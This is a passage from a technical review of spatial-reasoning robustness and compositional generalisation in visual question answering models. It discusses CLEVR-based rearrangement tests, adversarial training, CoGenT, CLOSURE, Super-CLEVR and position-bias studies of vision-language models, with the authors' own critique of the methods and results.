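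The second test examined the encoder's features more directly. Zhu and colleagues placed each of 1,000 pictures at the nine positions on a white background and compared the features that the encoder passes to the language model with the numerical representation of the caption. The similarity stayed nearly constant across positions. This is better evidence that the encoder preserves a picture's content when the picture moves, but the test left out the eight distracting pictures. An encoder could represent a picture less well when other pictures surround it.

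They infer from these tests that the bias arises in the language model. This doesn't contradict the position-code experiments, since an encoder can preserve what a picture shows at every location and also record the location.

Zhu and colleagues changed their explanation of what goes wrong in the language model between versions of their paper. In the first version, they blamed the position numbers of the image tokens, because the usual encoding makes the interaction between two tokens depend on the distance between their numbers. To correct this, they gave all image tokens the same number, without retraining. The average accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT, the model with the strongest bias, rose from 65% to 96%, and the differences between positions almost disappeared. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.3%, and varied slightly more between positions.

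In the later version, they attribute the bias to causal attention, the rule that each token in a language model can use information only from earlier tokens. Image tokens enter row by row, so a token from the top left never receives information from the bottom right. A comparison of image sizes counts against distance alone as the explanation. Larger images produce more tokens and therefore greater distances, but the pattern of errors stayed much the same. Smaller images even showed a stronger bias at places far from the text.

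The new remedy gives every image token some information about the whole image. It computes the average g of all image tokens and adds part of it to each token v_i:

v_i′ = v_i + λ(1 − cos(v_i, g)) g

The cosine measures how similar a token already is to the average, and λ limits how much the method adds. With λ = 0.5, the method adds 0.05 g to a token with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.4 g to one with a similarity of 0.2. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples so it could adapt to the altered tokens.

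The average accuracy of the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 70.1% to 86.1%, and the variance between positions fell from 0.95 to 0.12. The position bias was small to begin with, since a variance of 0.95 corresponds to a typical difference of only about one percentage point. Accuracy rose by 15 to 18 points at every position, so most of the gain has little to do with where the matching picture is.

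Answering "yes" more often would have the same effect, because every composite contains the matching picture and "yes" is always correct. The same doubt applies to LLaVA-NeXT's 96%. On POPE, which also asks about absent objects, the modified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 91.0%, compared with 90.9% before, so it has not begun to say "yes" to everything. But POPE uses single photographs, and measuring how often the models wrongly say "yes" in this task would require composites without the matching picture. The comparison also needs models given the same fine-tuning without the added term, since the training alone might account for part of the improvement.

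## Training on rearranged scenes

If a model fails when objects move, an obvious remedy is to train it on more arrangements. In their conference slides, Mouselinos and colleagues say that if a model had trained on every possible arrangement, no adversary could fool it by moving objects. They then ask whether the model would need all of them.

A perfect score after training on rearranged scenes would not be evidence of reasoning, because the model could be looking up stored answers. Arrangements left out of training make a better test, because the model has no stored answers for them.

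### Every arrangement on a small grid

To run this test, Mouselinos and colleagues built datasets small enough to cover completely. Each object stands on one cell of a 7 × 7 grid. Two objects have 49² = 2,401 arrangements and three have 49³ = 117,649. Four would have 49⁴ = 5,764,801, which was too many to compute with, so the researchers held one of the four still and brought the number back to 117,649. (The paper doesn't say how the datasets treat arrangements with two objects in the same cell.)

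Each dataset had one to ten questions, which needed one reasoning step, two steps or a mixture of both. The researchers trained RN, FiLM and TbD on a random X% of the arrangements and tested them on the rest. They ran ten trials, each with a new random training set. They report only the average across the three models because the models behaved so similarly.

The models needed more training examples as the number of objects and the variety of questions increased. The number and complexity of the questions mattered most, followed by the number of objects. The researchers plot these results as curves and don't state in the text what share of the arrangements the models needed. They conclude that the models need extra data "proportional to their task complexity". The experiment supports an increase, but it can't show that the increase is proportional because it has no numerical measure of complexity.

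Percentages also make the datasets hard to compare. Ten per cent of the two-object arrangements is 240 scenes, while ten per cent of the three-object arrangements is 11,765. If a model needed the same percentage of each, it would need 49 times as many scenes for three objects as for two. A model that had learned what "left of" means shouldn't need that many more examples just because a scene has a third object.

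### Looking up, copying and generalising

A look-up table would do no better than guessing on the arrangements left out of training, however large X was. Any model that does much better must have learned something that carries over to new scenes. If a network trained on 10% of the three-object arrangements answered nearly all the others correctly, it would be right about more than 100,000 scenes outside its training set, which is generalisation in the ordinary sense. The look-up argument therefore applies only when the training set covers almost every arrangement.

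This generalisation could still be shallow, because the training scenes are scattered at random over the grid. An object away from the edge can move one cell in four directions, so an arrangement of two such objects has eight close neighbours. If training includes 10% of the arrangements, the chance that it includes at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. At 50%, the chance is over 99%. Moving one object by one cell rarely changes which of two objects is further left, so a model could often be right by copying the answer from the most similar training scene.

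Leaving a whole region out of training would be a harder test. The researchers could have trained the models only on scenes with the red cube in the four left-hand columns and tested them with the cube in the other three. A model that compares positions should still do well, while one that copies from similar training scenes would have fewer close matches.

One advantage of the grid over the full CLEVR dataset is that a computer can check every arrangement. A model that got all of them right would have perfect worst-case robustness on that grid. Mouselinos and colleagues call a model robust when its accuracy on the unseen arrangements is close to 100%, but such a model could still fail on some arrangements that an adversary could exploit. If a model trained on 10% of the three-object arrangements scored 99% on the rest, it would still fail on about 1,060 of them.

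The models may have needed some of the data to learn to recognise objects. The paper doesn't say whether they started from scratch or from versions already trained on CLEVR. If they started from scratch, a network with 240 pictures had to learn both to recognise the objects and to compare their positions. Repeating the experiment with the State-Input Transformer, which receives a list of the objects, would remove the need to learn recognition.

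Models trained on the full CLEVR dataset do well on new arrangements after seeing only a tiny share of the possible ones. This is probably because CLEVR also varies the objects and questions, so what a model learns about "left of" from one pair of objects can help with another. The grid datasets, by contrast, use the same few objects in every scene.

Mouselinos and colleagues suggest reducing the need for data by building more structure into the models or making training more interactive. Their results are a reason to be cautious about adding structure, because TbD, whose modules give it far more structure than RN or FiLM, behaved much like them on the grid.

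### Training on the adversary's scenes

Mouselinos and colleagues also tried adversarial training, a standard defence that supplements a model's training data with correctly labelled examples meant to fool it. They trained an RN on scenes the adversary had rearranged. The RN became only marginally more robust and lost a little accuracy on the original CLEVR questions. The paper gives no figures for either change.

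One possible reason is that the adversary finds too few failures. In an average mini-game of 1,000 items, it changes about 26 of the RN's correct answers. A hundred such games would produce about 2,600 failures, less than 0.4% of the roughly 700,000 questions in CLEVR's training set. If the researchers added scenes on that scale, there may have been too few to have much effect on the RN's training.

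A network can learn to resist one adversary's attacks but remain vulnerable to others, so adversarial training usually needs new attacks as the network changes. The paper doesn't report whether the adversary kept training alongside the RN, or how many rearranged scenes the researchers used.

They tried this on only one architecture, the second weakest of the seven on CLEVR, so the result is little evidence about TbD or MDETR. It also does not show whether an equal number of random rearrangements would have worked as well. Including the State-Input Transformer would again be useful, because any robustness it gained from adversarial training could not come from better recognition of objects.

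The adversary's scenes all keep the original answer, so training on them could in principle teach a model to pay too little attention to position.

### Edits that change the answer

*MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) trained models on the opposite kind of change, using small edits to photographs and questions that usually change the answer. For example, if an edit removes one of two people from a photograph, the answer to "How many people are there?" changes from "two" to "one". The method predates today's vision-language models, and none of its edits moves an object.

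The editing program used outlines that people had drawn around objects in the photographs. It deleted an object mentioned in the question, and a second network filled the gap with plausible background. Other edits inverted an object's colour, added "not" to a question, or replaced or masked a word. The edits produced about 680,000 extra training examples, 28% with edited images and the rest with edited questions.

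Gokhale and colleagues then trained on each original together with its edited version. One part of the training objective compares the two answers:

loss = | cos(a, a*) − cos(â, â*) |

Here a and a* are the vectors for the correct answers before and after the edit, â and â* are the vectors for the model's answers, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. Suppose the edit changes the correct answer from "two" to "one", and the vectors for those answers have a cosine of 0.7. If the model answers "two" both times, its answer vectors have a cosine of 1, so the penalty is 0.3. This term measures only whether the model's answers differ by the right amount, and other terms reward correct answers.

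They tested the method on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about photographs. The common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets, so a model that has learned to answer "tennis" to any question beginning "What sport" does badly on it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of LXMERT, one of the two models they trained.

| Training | All questions | Yes/no | Numbers |
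|---|---|---|---|
| original examples | 46.2 | 42.8 | 18.9 |
| with edited examples | 59.7 | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| with edited examples and the full method | 69.5 | 93.2 | 67.2 |

The edited examples alone added 13.5 percentage points. The loss that compares paired answers was especially useful for number questions, on which the rest of the method alone reached only 47.2%.

The gain may come partly from a change in the mix of answers. Deleting objects lowers counts and turns some answers from "yes" to "no", so the edited examples make the training answers more varied. Models that rely on the most common training answers do badly on VQA-CP. LXMERT's original score on yes/no questions was below chance, as expected if it had learned answer patterns that are reversed in the test set. On VQA-v2, where training and test answers have similar distributions, the full method lowered LXMERT's accuracy from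 74.2% to 70.2%.

### Edits matched to the model's ability

In *VICO*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply answer-changing edits to CLEVR scenes and let the choice of edits adapt during training. They train two vision-language models together. The actor answers questions, and the EnvRewriter edits the scenes that the actor trains on.

They started with 2,000 CLEVR scenes and their questions. Before the main training, the rewriter learned from examples of edits that GPT-5 had proposed. Each round then goes as follows:

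1. The rewriter receives a picture, its scene graph, the question, the correct answer and the share of attempts in which the actor answers correctly. It proposes an edit, which may change an object's colour, material, size or shape, add or remove an object, or move one.
2. Software applies the edit to the scene graph, and Blender renders the new picture.
3. The software reruns the question's program on the edited scene graph to get the correct answer, which may have changed. It discards the scene if rendering fails or the question has become ambiguous.
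4. The actor answers the question eight times. Each response earns +1 if it is correct and in the required format, and −1 otherwise.
5. The training program makes responses that beat the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.
6. The rewriter trains on those of its edits that the actor answered correctly about half the time.

Step 5 explains why the aim is a success rate of one half. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, none differs from the average and the actor learns nothing. Lu and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the actor's chance of success. This product is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It falls to 0.11 when p is seven eighths and to zero when p is 0 or 1.

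The rewriter's reward is exp(−4(p − 0.5)²), where p is the fraction of correct responses in eight attempts. The rewriter learns only from edits with p between 0.35 and 0.65, which means three, four or five correct responses. Its training data includes each edit with four correct responses five times, and each edit with three or five correct responses four times.

This aim is the main difference between the rewriter and the CLEVR adversary, which earns its highest reward for making the tested model fail. The rewriter makes scenes easier when the actor fails too often. Its edits can also change the correct answer, so an actor that ignored them would lose reward.

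### Gains beyond CLEVR

Lu and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of questions about images, none of them from CLEVR. Five are mainly mathematics and logic problems with pictures (MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse, WeMath and LogicVista). ChartQA asks about charts, MMMU covers many academic subjects, and MMVP and BLINK focus on visual understanding. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, before and after training on the CLEVR scenes. The third column shows its accuracy after similar reinforcement learning without a rewriter, and the fourth shows its accuracy when the edits changed only the text.

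| Test | Before training | No rewriter | Text edits | Scene edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 67.7 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| MathVision | 31.5 | 37.8 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| MathVerse | 50.6 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| WeMath | 72.0 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 76.8 |
| LogicVista | 55.1 | 54.7 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| ChartQA | 76.9 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 86.3 |
| MMMU | 55.8 | 64.1 | – | 64.9 |
| MMVP | 77.7 | 78.3 | – | 80.3 |
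| BLINK | 68.9 | 66.1 | – | 69.9 |

Training with scene edits gave the highest score on every test. The overall average, which gives equal weight to the first six tests and the last three, rose from 63.2% to 68.4%. Reinforcement learning without the rewriter reached 65.4%, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for about two of the five points gained overall, and for nearly all the gain on MMMU.

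Memorised CLEVR answers would not help with a bar chart or a geometry problem, so the actor must have learned something more general. It may have learned to relate objects to one another better, or to work through a problem in more steps. The benchmark scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

They also don't show how much the choice of edits mattered. The run without a rewriter had less varied scenes, and variety alone might have helped. Lu and colleagues examined this separately on charts. Fixed sets of edited examples raised ChartQA accuracy from 76.9% to between 78.6% and 81.9%, while the full method reached 89.1%. The corresponding test for CLEVR would train the same model on random edits of the same 2,000 scenes.

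Most of the gain from CLEVR training seems to have come in the first round. Lu and colleagues repeated that round with three random seeds, and the models averaged 85.0% on ChartQA and 72.8% on MathVista, compared with published scores of 86.3% and 72.8% for the full CLEVR training. In the first round, the edits come from a rewriter that has learned from GPT-5's examples but not yet from its own results. The early gain therefore weakens the claim that repeated interaction between the two models drives the improvement, at least for CLEVR. The three runs also differed by up to 2.1 points on MathVista, so a gain as small as the one point on BLINK could be due to chance.

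The rewriter's edits also often missed the intended difficulty. In the third round of the chart experiment, the actor succeeded on 50.2% of its attempts at edited charts, almost exactly the target. But only 21% of the edits had success rates in the intended range of 35% to 65%, so the average must have combined many edits that were too easy with many that were too hard. By the fifth round, the average success rate had fallen to 37.5%, and only 11% of edits were in the range.

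Lu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the ideal success rate on edited charts. They argue that large edits can produce unnatural pictures, so as the actor improves, the ideal rate should move from one half towards the actor's success rate on unedited charts. The actor succeeded on 88.9% of unedited charts in the fifth round, so its success rate on edited charts should have risen. It fell instead, which suggests that the rewriter was making the charts too hard.

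Moving objects is one of four kinds of edit the rewriter can make to a CLEVR scene, and the reported scores don't separate the effect of moving objects from the effects of changing colours or adding objects. The nine tests also don't compare answers before and after a move. A direct test of robustness would run the CLEVR adversary against Qwen3-VL-8B before and after training, with the same scenes and number of attempts, and include a version of the model trained only on moved objects.

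## Tests on new combinations of attributes and question parts

Two tests built on CLEVR use new combinations, which rearranging a scene does not produce. CoGenT pairs colours with shapes in new ways, and CLOSURE puts familiar phrases in new places in the question. A related dataset, Super-CLEVR, also varies how objects look, how questions are worded and how common each attribute is.

### New pairings of colour and shape

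Johnson and colleagues included CoGenT, the Compositional Generalization Test, in the original CLEVR paper. It has two conditions:

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | all eight colours | all eight colours |

A model trains on condition A and then answers questions about conditions A and B. The training images include red spheres, red cylinders and blue cubes, but no red cubes.

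SAN, one of the 2016 networks, named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A and 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on colour hardly changed for spheres, whose possible colours are the same in both conditions. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%.

Later models do much better in condition A, but their accuracy still drops sharply in condition B. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent, including results after extra training on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from condition B. It also includes NS-VQA (Neural-Symbolic VQA), which Yi and colleagues proposed in 2018 and the rearrangement study left out. One part of NS-VQA turns the picture into a scene graph, another turns the question into a program, and ordinary code runs the program.

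| Model | A | B | A, after extra training on B | B, after extra training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only network | 55.2 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 54.9 |
| SAN | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| IEP | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| MDETR | 99.8 | 76.7 | – | – |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | – | – |

The text-only network loses four points even though it sees no pictures. In condition A, the wording of the questions gives away part of the answer because red objects are never cubes. A small part of the other models' losses may therefore come from guesses that no longer work outside condition A.

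Shape recognition suffers most in the later models. Kamath and colleagues found that MDETR's accuracy on questions about an object's shape fell from 99.98% to 34.68%. If a third of those questions concern spheres, a model that labelled every red cube a cylinder and every blue cylinder a cube would score about 33%. Mascharka and colleagues found a similar weakness in TbD, which identified the shape of 90% of objects with familiar pairings but only 22% of those with new ones. Its colour recognition fell less, from 91% to 84%. In one picture, TbD's search for cubes missed a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder.

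The design of condition A may explain why accuracy falls more for shape than for colour. Once a model can recognise spheres, it can separate cubes from cylinders by colour alone, so it can fit the training data without looking at their shape. The reverse shortcut is weaker, because knowing that an object is a cube still leaves four possible colours. Still, a network that is unsure of a colour could use shape to narrow it down, and SAN may have done this.

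Rearranging the objects in a condition A scene cannot expose the colour shortcut. Red objects in condition A are never cubes, so a model that judges shape by colour stays correct when the objects move.

Johnson and colleagues, who built IEP, don't find the failure surprising. They argue that a model that never sees red cubes has no incentive to learn that "red" refers to colour rather than shape. This argument is weaker for "red", because spheres come in every colour, but it holds well for "cube". A person would judge a cube by its corners because of experience outside the dataset. CoGenT therefore tests both the assumptions a model has before training and what it learns from the training data.

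### Misread objects or misread questions

NS-VQA runs its programs exactly, yet it has the lowest condition B score in the table apart from the text-only network. The likely cause is the part that processes the image. *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (2018) supports this explanation. It describes a model that scored perfectly in condition B when given the correct labels for every object, and it concludes that CoGenT's difficulty comes mostly from vision. However, those labels list colour and shape separately, so the model did not have to separate them itself, which is what CoGenT tests.

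FiLM's errors have a second source. Perez and colleagues tried building FiLM's scaling and shifting numbers for a new combination out of those for familiar ones:

cyan cubes = cyan spheres + brown cubes − brown spheres

Each term stands for the numbers that FiLM computes for "How many … are there?" With the combined numbers, FiLM correctly counted cyan cubes, a combination it had not seen in training. The method applied to about a third of the questions in condition B and raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%, and overall accuracy from 75.6% to 78.8%. The image-processing network did not change, so in the corrected cases it already had enough information, and the errors came from how FiLM had encoded the question.

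Extra training on condition B recovers most of the accuracy lost there, but it lowers some models' accuracy on condition A. IEP ends with 76.1% on A and 92.7% on B, nearly the reverse of its scores before the extra training. This would be expected if the network had swapped one association between colour and shape for the opposite one. FiLM loses 17.5 points on A, whereas TbD loses only 1.9 and does well on both conditions. IEP's developers expect that training on both conditions together would reduce the loss on A.

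Other designs have narrowed the gap. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports that a model that follows the grammatical structure of the question scored 97.35% on A and 83.50% on B without extra training. *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024) reports 99.1% on A for its model and claims the best generalisation among the methods it compares. A survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), concludes that later methods can reduce the failures on CoGenT but don't eliminate them.

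### Familiar phrases in new places

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) changes CLEVR's questions but not its pictures. CLEVR questions can identify an object by its position ("left of the cube") or by an attribute it shares with another object ("the same size as the cube"). Some kinds of CLEVR question use only position phrases, and *CLOSURE* replaces these with shared-attribute phrases.

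The four-object scene from earlier contains a large red rubber cube, a small blue metal cube, a large green rubber cylinder and a small red metal sphere. A question in the style of CLOSURE would be: "There is another rubber object that is the same size as the green cylinder; does it have the same color as the tiny shiny block?" Its program runs as follows:

1. `filter_color(green)` and `filter_shape(cylinder)` find the green cylinder, and `unique` confirms that there is only one.
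2. `same_size` returns all other objects of that size, which here means the red cube.
3. `filter_material(rubber)` keeps the red cube, and `unique` confirms that it is the only match.
4. `query_color` returns red.
5. A separate branch finds the small metal cube, and `query_color` returns blue.
6. `equal_color` compares red with blue and returns "no".

Every operation appears in CLEVR's training questions, but `same_size` and `equal_color` never appear in the same program. One training question may ask for the colour of an object that is the same size as the brown cube, and another may ask whether an object in front of the yellow thing has the same colour as the cylinder. Anyone who understands both questions can also answer one that combines `same_size` and `equal_color`.

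Bahdanau and colleagues made seven tests of this kind, each with 3,600 questions about ordinary CLEVR pictures. They trained the models on CLEVR alone. Besides FiLM, NS-VQA and IEP's module design, they tested MAC, a network by Hudson and Manning that examines the picture in a series of steps, each guided by part of the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, an example question for each test and the rough score expected from guessing.

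| Example | Guessing | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | IEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube the same size as the thing left of the ball? | 50 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| Is there a cube left of the thing that is the same size as the ball? | 50 | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| There is another cube the same size as the red cube; is it the same color as the ball? | 50 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
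| There is another cube the same size as the red cube; is it the same color as the ball left of the cylinder? | 50 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 |
| How many things are cubes or balls the same size as the cylinder? | 33 | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 |
| How many things are cubes left of the ball or cylinders the same size as the red thing? | 33 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 |
| What color is the thing that is left of the ball and the same size as the cube? | 36 | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 |

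The guessing rate for the "or" questions is one in three because the researchers allowed only the answers 1, 2 and 3, in equal numbers. The 36% guessing rate in the last row assumes that the questions ask about size, colour, material and shape equally often.

FiLM does about as well as random guessing on both kinds of "or" question. Question length isn't the main problem, since all four models score at least 91% on the most similar questions from CLEVR itself, except for FiLM's 75% on the longer "or" questions.

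### Wrong programs and fragile modules

NS-VQA scored 100% on CLEVR, so it reads the pictures and executes programs almost perfectly there. Its failures on CLOSURE come from the network that translates questions into programs. The results also vary widely between training runs. On the shorter "or" questions, NS-VQA averages 69.5% with a standard deviation of 28 points, although the runs are practically identical on CLEVR. CLEVR accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the translator has learned how "or" works.

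Moving objects wouldn't reveal this fault either, because the program depends only on the question.

"Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning", the paper that introduced IEP, had already reported a related weakness in the model's translator. After training only on questions with short programs, IEP scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones. SAN, which doesn't use programs, scored 64.3% on the long questions. IEP's translator had learned to write short programs, so it left out steps that the long questions needed.

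To test the rest of the system separately, Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the correct programs. IEP's modules still scored 44.8% on the shorter "or" questions, compared with 94.4% on similar CLEVR questions. On the second question in the table, they scored 79.3%, compared with 98.3%. This is surprising because the design was meant to let modules combine freely. In an earlier study using SQOOP, a much simpler dataset whose questions are about whether one object stands in a given relation to another, the same modules generalised perfectly when arranged in a tree.

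The researchers suspected that the problem lay in the connections between modules. Each IEP module passes on a large three-dimensional block of numbers, which can hold details that only the module that usually follows can interpret. A module placed after an unfamiliar one would then receive input unlike any in its training.

Their replacement, Vector-NMN, passes on much less. For each learned feature c, a module keeps only the largest value at any location in its output F:

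v_c = max F_c(x, y), over all x and y

Each module in Vector-NMN receives the picture directly and outputs a short list of numbers. The modules share most of their weights. With correct programs, Vector-NMN scored at least 98.4% on the first four questions in the table and 91.5% on the shorter "or" questions. Its one clear remaining failure was the "and" question, where it scored 86.3%, compared with 98.1% on similar CLEVR questions.

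Bahdanau and colleagues also tried giving IEP's modules the picture directly, and sharing the weights without reducing the output to a list. Neither change was enough, so the reduction seems to matter most. But Vector-NMN still needs a translator to turn questions into programs, and its accuracy on the "and" question fell from 86.3% to 32.5% when it had to use predicted programs.

### Learning from 36 examples

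Training on a few examples of each new question type recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers took 36 examples from each of the seven tests, 252 in all, repeated them 300 times and mixed them into the CLEVR training data. When the new examples included their programs, NS-VQA reached 100% accuracy on every test.

Without the programs, NS-VQA had to search for ones that gave the right answers. It still reached at least 99.5% on six tests, but only 51.2% on the "and" question. The translator gave the correct program such a low probability that the search never tried it, so the model had no success to learn from. MAC, which doesn't use programs, improved from 63.7% to 93.0% on that question but reached only 80.7% and 83.3% on the two comparison tests.

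These results make it harder to interpret a CLOSURE failure as a lasting inability. NS-VQA failed on the "or" questions in many runs, but 36 examples of each kind of question were enough to correct this. People presumably wouldn't need any examples.

### Four changes in Super-CLEVR

CoGenT and CLOSURE each change one thing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, replaced the cubes, spheres and cylinders with 21 models of cars, motorbikes, aeroplanes, buses and bicycles, and varied four factors separately:

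- **Visual complexity.** The vehicles are plain, have parts with their own colours and materials, or also carry patterns such as dots and stripes. The layout and questions stay the same.
- **Question redundancy.** The questions contain no unnecessary details, some, or as many as possible. If a scene has only one bus, "large" and "behind the cyan car" add nothing to "the bus".
- **Concept distribution.** Shapes, colours and materials are equally common, or some are much rarer than others. In the most uneven version, each colour is half as common as the one before, so the commonest of the eight occurs 128 times as often as the rarest.
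- **Concept compositionality.** Colours are independent of the type of vehicle or tied to it, as in CoGenT.

Li and colleagues trained each model on one version and tested it on others. They report the relative loss (a − b)/a, where a is accuracy on the training version and b is accuracy on another. For concept distribution, they use a slightly different formula based on common and rare concepts. The models include NSCL, which learns what words such as "red" mean while it runs a program on the detected objects, and their own P-NSVQA. The table gives each model's accuracy on the default version and its average relative loss for each factor, all in per cent.

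| Model | Default accuracy | Visual complexity | Redundancy | Distribution | Compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 53.3 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| MDETR | 82.4 | 9.8 | 19.1 | 36.3 | 9.5 |
| NSCL | 89.1 | 15.6 | 0.9 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| NS-VQA | 92.8 | 17.5 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 11.4 |
| P-NSVQA | 95.8 | 12.9 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 7.0 |

No model is robust to every change. Unnecessary details in a question hardly affect the three models that run programs, since an extra filter for "large" still selects the same bus when there is only one. MDETR's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 66.3% when it was trained on highly redundant questions and tested on questions without redundancy. In a similar experiment on GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, MDETR also lost more accuracy than the program-based models.

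FiLM and MDETR lose less accuracy than P-NSVQA when the vehicles look different, but FiLM's small drop is easy to misread because its accuracy was low to begin with. After training on plain vehicles, FiLM scored 60.0% on plain vehicles and 56.0% on patterned ones, a drop of 4.0 percentage points. P-NSVQA fell from 96.8% to 79.8% but remained far more accurate.

P-NSVQA improves on NS-VQA by keeping track of uncertainty. Suppose a question asks for the colour of the truck, and the vision system rates one vehicle as 55% likely to be a bus and 45% likely to be a truck. NS-VQA takes the more likely label, finds no truck and can't answer. P-NSVQA multiplies the probabilities across all the steps and can still choose that vehicle, because the question makes sense only if there is a truck. It also assigns probabilities to spatial relations, with less confidence when two objects are close together.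 This might help in the crowded scenes that the CLEVR adversary tended to produce, but Li and colleagues didn't test rearrangement.

### Robustness and generalisation side by side

The next table combines these results with those of the rearrangement study by Mouselinos and colleagues. All figures are percentage accuracies. The rearrangement column gives the average for games of ten items. The CLOSURE column gives the unweighted average of the seven tests for models without extra training or supplied programs. A dash means none of the studies discussed here gives a result.

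| Model | CLEVR | Adversarial rearrangement | CoGenT, A → B | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 61.8 | 80.3 → 68.7 | – |
| RN | 93.2 | 80.5 | – | – |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 98.3 → 75.6 | 56.9 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 84.3 | 96.6 → 73.7 | 64.5 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 98.8 → 75.4 | – |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.8 → 76.7 | – |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.8 | 89.3 | – | – |
| MAC | 98.9 | – | – | 73.8 |
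| NS-VQA | 99.8 | – | 99.8 → 63.9 | 77.2 |
| Vector-NMN | 98.0 | – | – | 75.6 |

How well a model withstands adversarial rearrangement of scenes doesn't predict how well it does on CoGenT. TbD and MDETR lose less than half as many correct answers as FiLM and IEP when scenes are rearranged, but all four lose about 23 percentage points of accuracy between CoGenT's conditions A and B.

Those four losses may be similar because every model learned to tell cubes from cylinders by colour. The size of the loss would then depend largely on how many questions require that distinction, however well the model handled everything else. In that case, CoGenT would show that all four models use the same shortcut but little about how they differ. NS-VQA may fall further because misreading one shape can leave its program with no object to work on.

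Models' results on CLOSURE can't yet be compared with their results on rearranged scenes. Only FiLM and IEP have results on both, and they lose almost the same share of answers when the adversary rearranges the scenes. The two models that withstand rearrangement best, TbD and MDETR, have no CLOSURE score.

The two tests of new combinations also rank the models differently. NS-VQA has the lowest score in CoGenT's condition B and the highest average on CLOSURE, although its lead over Vector-NMN and MAC is small compared with the variation between training runs. A model can therefore do well on one kind of new combination and poorly on another. CoGenT mainly tests how well a model recognises objects, while CLOSURE tests how well it interprets questions.

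Rows in the table also combine results from different versions of a model. The SAN in the CoGenT column has a stronger final classifier than the original design. IEP was trained on 18,000 programs for CoGenT but on all 700,000 for CLOSURE, where it also had a different translator. TbD's CoGenT result comes from a version that used coarser image features than the one that scored 99.1% on CLEVR. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the differences between versions couldn't hide a strong link between results on rearranged scenes and results on CoGenT. For such a link to exist, TbD and MDETR would have needed to keep far more of their accuracy in condition B than FiLM and IEP did.

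## Controlled position tests on general vision-language models

The seven models in the rearrangement study had all trained on CLEVR. General vision-language models learn from far more varied images, so their answers might depend less on where an object stands. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test this by moving an object, the whole image or an imagined viewer. The newest models named in these studies are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and both developers have since released newer ones.

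### One object in every cell

Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *CIVET*, placed a single flat object on a plain background divided into a 9 × 9 grid. Four shapes, six colours and three finishes (plain, matte or glossy) make 72 objects. Each object appeared in each of the 81 cells, which gives 5,832 scenes. The researchers asked for the object's shape, colour or finish and listed the possible answers in the question. Moving the object changes none of these properties, so the correct answer stays the same.

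They tested four vision-language models from 2024 (LLaVA-NeXT with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Molmo-O 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B) and CLIP, a network from 2021 that scores how well a text matches an image. LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo use CLIP to process images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last row covers a different kind of question, "Where is the object?", with nine possible answers such as "top left".

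| Question about | Guessing | CLIP | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Molmo-O 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 25 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Colour | 17 | 95 | 88 | 76 | 98 | 99 |
| Sheen | 50 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| Place in the image | 11 | 14 | 42 | 47 | 62 | 61 |

Accuracy varied from cell to cell. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly in almost every cell of the lower part of the image, but scored only 83% and 90% in the two top corners. If each of the 72 objects contributes one question per cell, 83% means 12 errors. At a uniform error rate of 3%, a cell would average about two errors, and the chance of any of the 81 cells having 12 would be less than one in a thousand. LLaVA-NeXT 7B was also weakest in the top corners, so the drop in accuracy there is almost certainly real.

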